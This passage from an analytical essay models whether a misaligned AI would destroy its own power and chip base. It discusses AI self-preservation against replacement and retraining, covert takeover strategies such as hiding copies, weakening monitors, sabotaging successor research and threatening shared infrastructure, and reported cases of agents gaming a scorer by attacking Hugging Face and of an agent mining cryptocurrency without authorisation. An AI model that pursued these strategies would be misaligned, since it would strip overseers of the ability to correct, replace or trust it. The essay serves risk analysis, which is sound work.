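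Fighting may also destroy the computing power the AI is fighting for. Suppose it can use 10 units through sharing and could seize another 15. Preparing the attack uses up 3 units, and the fighting destroys 40% of all the computers. The AI keeps 60% of 25 units, or 15, minus the 3 it used to prepare, which leaves 12, slightly more than it had. If the fighting destroyed more than 48%, the AI would do better to keep sharing. And if it had only a 70% chance of winning and lost everything otherwise, it could expect just 8.4 units on average, even with 40% damage.

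People also respond to what an AI is able to do, so having an option can leave the AI worse off even if it never uses it. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that having more information can make a player worse off when other players know the player has it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives an example in which an AI knows whether a defender is strong or weak and may reveal it. An attacker takes the AI's silence as a sign that the defender is weak and launches a major attack. The AI would do better if it could promise beforehand never to reveal anything. Similarly, if people know an AI could seize the power grid, they might take away access it would otherwise have kept.

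In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) consider an agent that doesn't care what happens in one region of the world, such as the region where people live. They call a plan for that region a "cheap lunch" if it returns all the resources it uses and produces more. Solar panels are an example, since they eventually repay the energy it took to make them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if the extra resources let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every best plan interferes in the region. An agent that cares slightly about the region will still interfere if it gains more elsewhere than it loses there.

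The proof doesn't cover an AI that wrecks its own power supply, because that plan doesn't return the resources it uses and so isn't a "cheap lunch". The model also leaves out most of what makes an AI's dependence on infrastructure important. Its agent is separate from the world it acts on, so that world doesn't contain the agent's computers unless someone adds them as a special case. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge this and say they can represent an agent's death only crudely. They also represent other agents only through the main agent's predictions of its actions' outcomes.

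Their result applies much better once an AI no longer needs people. They expect it to trade with people only while trade yields more than force, and they think it's reasonable to assume that trade does yield more while the machine isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole. After that, the land itself becomes valuable. They estimate that a square metre receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds about 100 million joules in plants and other living matter. Burning everything alive on it would yield about as much energy as ten days of sunlight, so an AI seeking energy would have more reason to cover the land with solar panels.

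Richer resources elsewhere wouldn't necessarily save people. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI can take both the Sun's energy and the energy stored in living things. An indifferent AI would take the latter whenever it yielded more energy than collecting it used. While the AI depends on human workers, it would also have to count the loss of its workforce, but not once it can do without them.

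### What restraint still permits

An AI that avoids damaging its resource base can still do a lot of harm. It could quietly use other people's computers. If 10 million AI chips are in operation, 1% of their time equals the full-time use of 100,000 chips, and many owners might mistake a loss of that size for ordinary inefficiency. An AI could also earn money through remote work or fraud and pay for servers like any other customer. Because it would depend on systems that other people run, it would have good reason to prevent a war or a blackout, and equally good reason to hide from anyone who might remove it.

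An AI could also damage infrastructure selectively. It loses nothing directly when a competitor's data centre burns down, and may gain if the competitor's customers, electricity or chip orders become available. Stuxnet showed that software can wreck one kind of machine while leaving the rest of a country's infrastructure working. The AI could also target the systems people use to control it, such as the monitoring systems that would detect it.

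An AI that attacks a rival may also harm itself, depending on what infrastructure they share. An attack on TSMC's factories would hurt every AI that expected to need new chips. A local power failure might spread to the attacker's own site. Attacks on a rival's software or cooling system carry less of this risk. But any attack may provoke people to search for the culprit, and that could harm the AI more than removing the rival helped it.

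The most patient course for an AI is to make itself hard to do without. An AI that runs hospital schedules, freight and electricity trading doesn't have to resist being switched off if switching it off would do people too much harm. In the model, people's dependence raises p, because they put up with the AI for longer, and it may also raise r. Sienicki and Sienicki note that delegating work to AI doesn't by itself amount to permanent disempowerment, since people may still hold effective decision rights and have something to replace the AI with. An AI that wanted to prevent its own replacement would target those alternatives. It could do so without breaking the law or damaging equipment, for example by undercutting their prices until they went out of business.

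### Why a threat to shared infrastructure is hard to believe

An AI that would rather wait than destroy the power grid might still threaten to destroy it. Suppose it demands control of more data centres and says that it will bring down the grid if people refuse. With the original numbers, carrying out the threat after a refusal is worth 10 to the AI and continuing to wait is worth 40, so it would lose 30 by following through. People who know this can refuse safely.

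The threat becomes credible if the AI has no prospect of independence. Disruption is then worth 10 and sharing only 9, so the AI would rather carry out the threat than accept a refusal. But a small concession would prevent this. If people gave the AI enough extra computing power to raise S from 10 to 12, sharing would be worth 10.8 and the AI would prefer it to disruption.

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, uses a similar bargaining model and argues that two obstacles to a deal are especially likely between people and AI systems. One is a lack of information. People find it hard to measure what an AI can do or see how it reasons, so they may dismiss a threat it would carry out. The other is a lack of commitment. An AI that accepts extra computing power today may be stronger next year because of it, and nothing obliges it to keep to the old terms.

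AI systems might be able to partly solve the commitment problem, which would help them make threats as well as promises. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes agents that bind themselves in ways others can verify, for instance by handing their remaining decisions to a successor. An AI could give a simple program control of the grid and have it shut the grid down if people refuse the AI's demands. The shutdown would still harm the AI, but the AI could no longer call it off. The AI would first have to convince people that the program exists and that the AI can't override it, and they might then try to find and remove the program.

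An AI could also threaten a 10% risk of a blackout instead of a certain one, which would cut its expected loss from 30 to 3. If people refused its demand, it would still gain nothing from taking that risk unless it expected them to believe its next threat. A better target for the AI would be something that people need and it doesn't, such as household water supplies or payment systems, as long as the workers who maintain its chips and power could still do their jobs.

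Refusing to work may be the threat that least harms an AI's own interests. An AI that stops scheduling operations or routing freight destroys nothing, and it can start again as soon as people give in. The strength of the threat depends on how much people rely on the AI, so a hospital that can still work by hand has much less reason to give in.

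## When an AI might act early or damage its base anyway

In the three-option model, an AI that wants control usually does best to wait until it no longer needs people. That result assumes a fixed chance of success after waiting, but the chance depends on how long the AI waits, because people may replace it or change its goals in any year before then.

### How long an AI can afford to wait

Let

- h be the chance in any one year that the AI loses its position, because people replace it or correct its goals
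- T be the number of years until it can do without people
- w be the chance that its attempt succeeds then.

If h is the same every year, waiting succeeds with probability

w(1 − h)^T

Suppose that independence is ten years away and w is 0.8. Waiting then has about a 0.28 chance of success if h is 0.1, and about a 0.02 chance if h is 0.3. If acting now has a 0.1 chance of success, as in the original model, the AI should wait in the first case and act now in the second. The two options have equal chances of success when h is about 0.19.

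The tipping point depends heavily on the length of the wait:

| Years until independence (T) | Highest yearly risk at which waiting still beats acting now |
|---|---|
| 2 | 65% |
| 5 | 34% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 10% |
| 50 | 4% |

Lee's median forecast for self-sufficient AI is 50 years away, so an AI that agreed with Lee would have little reason to wait. But if self-sufficiency is that far off, an early attempt would probably fail, because the AI would have to survive the damage. If the chance of success now is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the limit at 50 years rises from 4% to about 8%.

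h is hard to estimate for a real system. Developers replace their models often. For example, Anthropic's robot experiments used one version of Claude in August 2025 and a much newer one less than a year later. An AI that cared about preserving its own version would therefore face a very high h. But an AI loses almost nothing if its successor pursues the same goal, so h should count only the replacements that end the pursuit of that goal.

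The AI can also wait a year and then reconsider, which is worthwhile if its chance of success grows by more than h/(1 − h) in that year. At h = 0.19, the chance has to grow by about 23%, which is also the average yearly growth needed to get from 0.1 to 0.8 in ten years. If progress came all at once, such as with the opening of an automated chip factory in year nine, the AI would have to wait through eight years in which its position hardly improved.

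### Acting early without breaking anything

Time pressure gives an AI a reason to act soon, but the AI still depends just as much on electricity and chips. It would therefore prefer an early move that keeps both available.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, imagines such a move in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. In this scenario, agents secretly keep themselves running inside an AI company and weaken the systems meant to detect them. They then win over newer, more capable models. As the company hands more of its work to AI, the agents come to control the company and the development of later models. By then governments and armies may depend on those models. Every stage requires the company's data centres to keep working, and people supply the chips and power throughout.

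She thinks leading agents will probably be able to establish such a hidden foothold within about six months of her August 2026 essay. This forecast covers only the first stage, and the later stages depend on how much work companies and governments hand over.

A failed attempt could still lead people to damage the base while trying to stop the AI. A company that found hidden copies of an AI on its servers might switch off a data centre. If the copies had spread across many companies, governments might consider shutting down large parts of the internet. Claim two is only about what an AI would choose to destroy, so it doesn't rule out this kind of damage.

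### A patient AI and a hurried one

Two well-known accounts of AI catastrophe seem to disagree about whether an AI would wait. The AI waits in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and his co-authors. In one of its two endings, called "race", the United States uses a superintelligent AI to industrialise quickly and build many robots, unaware that the AI is deceiving it. The AI meets little resistance because people wanted the robots anyway. By 2029 people know that the AIs could overpower them, but they trust the AIs more with each week that nothing happens.

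In the *AI 2027* scenario, the AI starts killing people only when robots can take over. This happens in mid-2030, in a passage that *My response to AI 2027* (2025) quotes. The AI has been covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, finds the remaining people in the way, and releases biological weapons. Everybody dies, even though the AI never damages its resource base.

The AI loses little by waiting because T is short and h is low. Kokotajlo explained why he expected a short T in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025. Like Davidson and Hadshar, he expected AI to direct human workers first and robots to replace them later, with converted car factories making the robots. He argued that a fully automatic economy could in principle double in size every few weeks, because grass can do this with only sunlight and a little water.

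The comparison with grass shows that physics allows rapid doubling, but it is little evidence of how soon anyone could build machines that do it, because grass grows all its parts from one cell and needs no chip factory. If T were 20 years instead of two, the same AI would do better to act once its yearly risk exceeded only 10%.

*My response to AI 2027* objects that only one side in the scenario benefits from superhuman technology, and asks what would happen if people had it too. In the formula, better defences lower w. Suppose people spent the ten years improving disease surveillance and vaccines, and w fell from 0.8 to 0.3. At h = 0.1, waiting would then have about a 0.10 probability of success, hardly better than acting now. Expected future defences can therefore make an AI more likely to act early, unless they also make an early attempt harder.

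In *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would want to stop people from building others, because it would rather not share the universe's resources with them. They call this an urgent goal "with a deadline that the ASI doesn't control" and suggest that it might force a young AI to act prematurely. They also expect an AI to prefer fast plans in general, because a plan that takes a week has fewer chances to go wrong than one that takes a century.

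Rivals raise h. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that people replace the AI and an independent 10% chance that a rival overtakes it. With only one of these risks, the AI would do much better to wait. With both, h is 0.19, and an AI that waits ten years is slightly less likely to succeed than one that acts now.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't estimate how soon a rival would arrive, so their argument supports a possible motive for haste but not a likely date. Even in a hurry, their AI prepares before it breaks anything. It avoids suspicion, puts copies of itself where people won't look, and acquires its own supply chains, partly through hired helpers who don't know about one another. It disarms people only after that. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect the AI to want a power supply that would keep working through a pandemic or a nuclear explosion, which it would have no reason to want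 if it were indifferent to its base.

Both accounts describe an AI that preserves what it needs, but they differ over how much time it has. An AI might not have to fight its rivals. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a coalition of superintelligences that agree to share resources, but point out that its members would still object to newcomers.

### Successors as rivals

An AI's next rival may be the model its own developer is training. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that an AI has much the same reasons to fear a more capable AI as people have. He disputes the common assumption that any AI able to improve itself would do so.

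Giving the successor the same training objective would not make it safe for the older AI. Salib imagines an AI that developers reward for making paperclips. It learns to make them by bending metal and comes to value the bending. It then trains a better AI with the same rewards, and the new AI discovers that casting paperclips in moulds is faster. The successor makes more paperclips, but it uses up metal that the older AI wanted to bend. Even an exact copy can compete with the older AI for metal if each AI values only the metal it bends itself.

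Salib then considers three abilities: noticing this danger, building a better AI, and making the better AI share one's goals. He argues that they will probably appear in that order, because most people can follow the argument for the danger, a few can improve AI, and nobody has solved the last problem. An AI of roughly human ability would therefore decline to improve itself. He predicts that progress would level off at that point, at least if the AIs could influence it.

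A misaligned AI might not have time to wait, since people would go on building better models. Salib suggests that AIs could respond by sabotaging human research, for example by corrupting data or producing false results. They would also have a motive for sabotage that people lack, because a developer stops running a model once it has a better one.

Sabotage of this kind reduces h, the yearly risk. If it cut h from 0.3 to 0.1, a ten-year wait would succeed with a probability of 0.28 instead of 0.02. If people caught the AI and removed it early in the wait, the plan would fail, but sabotage followed by waiting would still beat acting now as long as the chance of being caught was below about 64%. Most of this sabotage would leave the AI's power and chips alone. Damaging research computers, another of Salib's examples, would be riskier because the AI may run on the same machines.

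The weak point in the argument is the assumption that AIs will typically value what they achieve themselves. The agents that attacked Hugging Face often behaved differently. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agent that started the main message board sent a file of its findings to a newer agent with the same task and far more time, and let it take over the research. Other agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

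This is only partial evidence against Salib. The newcomer was working on an identical task, and many of the agents that made sacrifices believed they had already spoiled their own chances. None of the agents had to decide whether to help train a more capable model with different goals.

### Goals that give no reason to protect the base

So far we have assumed that the AI would still have something to lose ten years from now. But an AI told to win an auction that closes at five o'clock loses nothing if the power fails at six. Premise 2c, that the AI's goals give it more reason to keep running than to do the damage, is false for such a system even if it fully understands the damage.

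Whether an AI would accept later losses for a gain today depends on how much it values later years. Suppose an action gains it 2 units of its goal today but loses it 1 unit every year from next year on. If the AI values each year at a fraction g of the year before, the total loss is worth g/(1 − g) units today. At g = 0.9 the loss is 9, which outweighs the gain, so the AI would not act. At g = 0.5 the loss is only 1, and at g = 0.1 it is about 0.11, so the AI would act in both cases.

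Most tasks people give AI systems today last from minutes to days, so claim two offers very little protection against current systems. These systems also have little motive for a takeover, so the remaining risk is that one of them wrecks something as a by-product of finishing its work.

Destroying its surroundings can even serve an AI's goal. Salib cites a 2008 paper on programs that learned to play video games and were penalised for getting killed. Some of them found complicated sequences of moves that crashed the game just before they would have lost. Their designers had penalised losing but attached no value to the game continuing, so the programs avoided a penalty by destroying the only environment they could act on. A more capable AI with a goal such as "never record a failure" could likewise treat the loss of the recording system as a way to meet that goal.

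How long a copy runs is a poor guide to how long-term its goals are, though. Cotra points out that the agents' projects in July 2026 outlasted several agent "lifetimes", as one agent stopped and others carried on. An agent with an hour left may still protect a server for the sake of the agents that come after it.

### Misjudging the damage

An AI with strong reasons to protect its base may still destroy it by mistake because it overestimates its independence. Suppose that running a power and chip industry takes 20 essential skills, and that the AI has practised none of them at full scale. If it thinks it has a 99% chance of mastering each one, it will put its chance of mastering them all at 82%. If the real chance is 90% for each, its chance of mastering them all is 12%.

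An AI could also underestimate how far damage spreads. Suppose it disables one substation to hurt a rival, and each failure causes r further failures on average. As long as r is below 1, the expected total is 1/(1 − r). An AI that thinks r is 0.8 expects 5 failures. If r is really 0.95, the expected total is 20, and one of those failures may be in the AI's own power supply. A small error in r matters most in a grid where r is already close to 1.

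Greater intelligence should reduce such errors, but choosing among plans reintroduces some of them. An AI that compares a thousand plans will tend to pick one whose chance of success it has overestimated, because overestimates make plans look better. The same effect occurs across a group of AIs. If each of 20 AIs independently has a 2% chance of badly overestimating its prospects, there is about a 33% chance that at least one does, and that one is the most likely to act.

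The agents attacked Hugging Face because of a mistake. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks, but they thought an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers they had not obtained in the intended way. Wijk and colleagues believe OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had, without breaking into another company.

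The agents also made errors about their own working environments. Some environments had restarted for no clear reason, and the agents wanted to learn how to cause a restart. One volunteered to try and never reported back, and the others warned everyone not to repeat the experiment. Another agent wrongly concluded from very few cases that the restarts followed a schedule, and told a team to prepare for the next one.

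The group survived these mistakes because hundreds of other agents were still running and could learn from what went wrong. An AI that misjudged a continental power grid might have no unaffected copies left to do the same. That risk would give it a reason to experiment on something small first, which again takes time and may attract attention.

### Many AIs on one base

Even AIs that judge everything correctly may ruin a resource they share. Suppose ten AIs with different goals draw on the same power and cooling systems. Each can gain 1 unit by running its chips harder, but the extra wear does 3 units of damage, shared equally among the ten. An AI that does this loses only 0.3 units from the wear it causes, so it comes out 0.7 ahead. If all ten do it, each loses 3 units to gain 1.

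A single AI that owned the whole system would bear the full loss and hold back. Each of two AIs would also hold back, because half the loss is 1.5, which is still more than the gain. With these numbers, an AI gains more than it loses only when more than three share the system. An AI can therefore have a real interest in preserving its base and still damage it once enough others have a share.

Something similar happened shortly before the attack on Hugging Face. On 4 July 2026, OpenAI's agents together used a shared internal software service so heavily that it went down. OpenAI began a security investigation the next day, and on 6 July it switched to a fresh copy of the service, which erased the messages that agents had been leaving there. Wijk and colleagues saw almost no records of the agents' reasoning from that period, so we can't tell from their report whether any agent foresaw the outage.

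A later group of agents developed rules for sharing. An agent could own a file, ask others to hold off, or veto a step. In one case, after a file vanished and its owner had gone silent, a teammate looked up how others had handled a similar situation, announced a countdown, and restored the file only when nobody objected. In another case, an agent invited objections to a riskier step but allowed only about 40 seconds for them.

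AIs may eventually be better at such arrangements than people are. Salib suggests that they could show one another their code, or predict one another because they are copies, and that the first AIs able to improve themselves would be a small group. Copies that share one goal would not face the problem, because each would treat all of the harm as its own. The example applies best to AIs that compete for different owners, and those owners may not want them to cooperate.

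### Orders from people

An AI may also damage infrastructure because somebody told it to. Salib notes that people could deliberately use AI for bioterrorism or chemical warfare, and that this wouldn't require an AI able to improve itself. People have already chosen to attack infrastructure, as they did with Ukraine's power supply.

Claim two does not apply to an obedient AI, because the decision belongs to whoever gives the orders, and they may not depend on the infrastructure or may care more about harming an enemy. A government at war might order an attack on a foreign grid while its own data centres kept running at home. A small group that wanted civilisation to collapse would not be deterred by the loss of AI as well.

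An AI that did what such a person asked would not be misaligned with that user, though it might be with its developer. A misaligned AI with plans of its own, however, might refuse or do the job badly if the target supplied its chips. Relying on this would be unwise, because the same AI would have no objection to attacks on things it didn't need.

### What agents wanted in two real cases

Whether real systems seek resources for the long term is a question about motives, and two cases that became public in 2026 offer some evidence. The attack on Hugging Face is the better documented. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the recorded reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label their motives. An agent could have several:

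| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model had to assign each agent one main motive, it labeled about 60 of them as trying to understand the scorer or access its code. The investigators didn't have time to check the model's labels by hand.

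The 66 agents interested in infrastructure and login details are the closest thing here to the instrumental goals that Carlsmith's argument relies on. Nobody had told the agents to collect these, and some reasoned that general capabilities might be useful to the group later. But that use was only days away, and its purpose was to pass a test. The agents also did little to protect what they had gained. They worked hard to deceive the automatic scorer but rarely reasoned about hiding from people. Cotra writes that they were not trying very hard to be sneaky or to play a long game, but thinks they easily could have if they had been concerned about human investigators.

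Wijk and colleagues looked almost entirely at the week from 7 to 13 July. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded three important questions: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, and whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. The report is good evidence that current agents will seek resources nobody offered them when a task seems impossible otherwise, but it doesn't show whether they would still want those resources after the task ended.

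The other case involves ROME, an AI agent built for multi-step programming work. A team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba introduced it in *Let It Flow* (2025). During training, ROME opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and diverted some of the chips it was running on to cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first took this activity for an ordinary security breach and later traced it to the model, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*.

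Money and computing power are standard examples of instrumental goals, and Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) made that connection. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* more cautiously described the mining as a side effect of training by reward, not a conscious decision. An optimiser can seek money without being conscious, so whether the agent was conscious matters less here than whether it had any use for the money.

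There is reason to doubt that it had. The team's paper, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining*, says the task instructions didn't ask for the mining and the tasks didn't require it. If the coins didn't raise the agent's score, there is no obvious reason training would have rewarded collecting them. The agent may have been imitating something in its training data, since people who break into computers often use them to mine cryptocurrency. Or it may have learned a general habit of acquiring resources, which would be much more worrying. We can't tell which from the mining alone.

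The mining was also a poor way to secure resources, because it took computing power away from the agent's own training and set off the alarms that led the researchers to stop it. An agent that valued its position would have weighed a few coins against the risk of losing its access. This agent either never made that comparison or got it badly wrong, and either way its need for the chips did not restrain it.

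Evidence of long-term resource seeking would be much stronger if an agent repeatedly accepted a worse result on its current task, in different settings, to keep money or computing power for later. Neither ROME nor the agents that attacked Hugging Face are known to have done this. Their behaviour shows that an AI can take resources without permission well before it has any plan to keep them.
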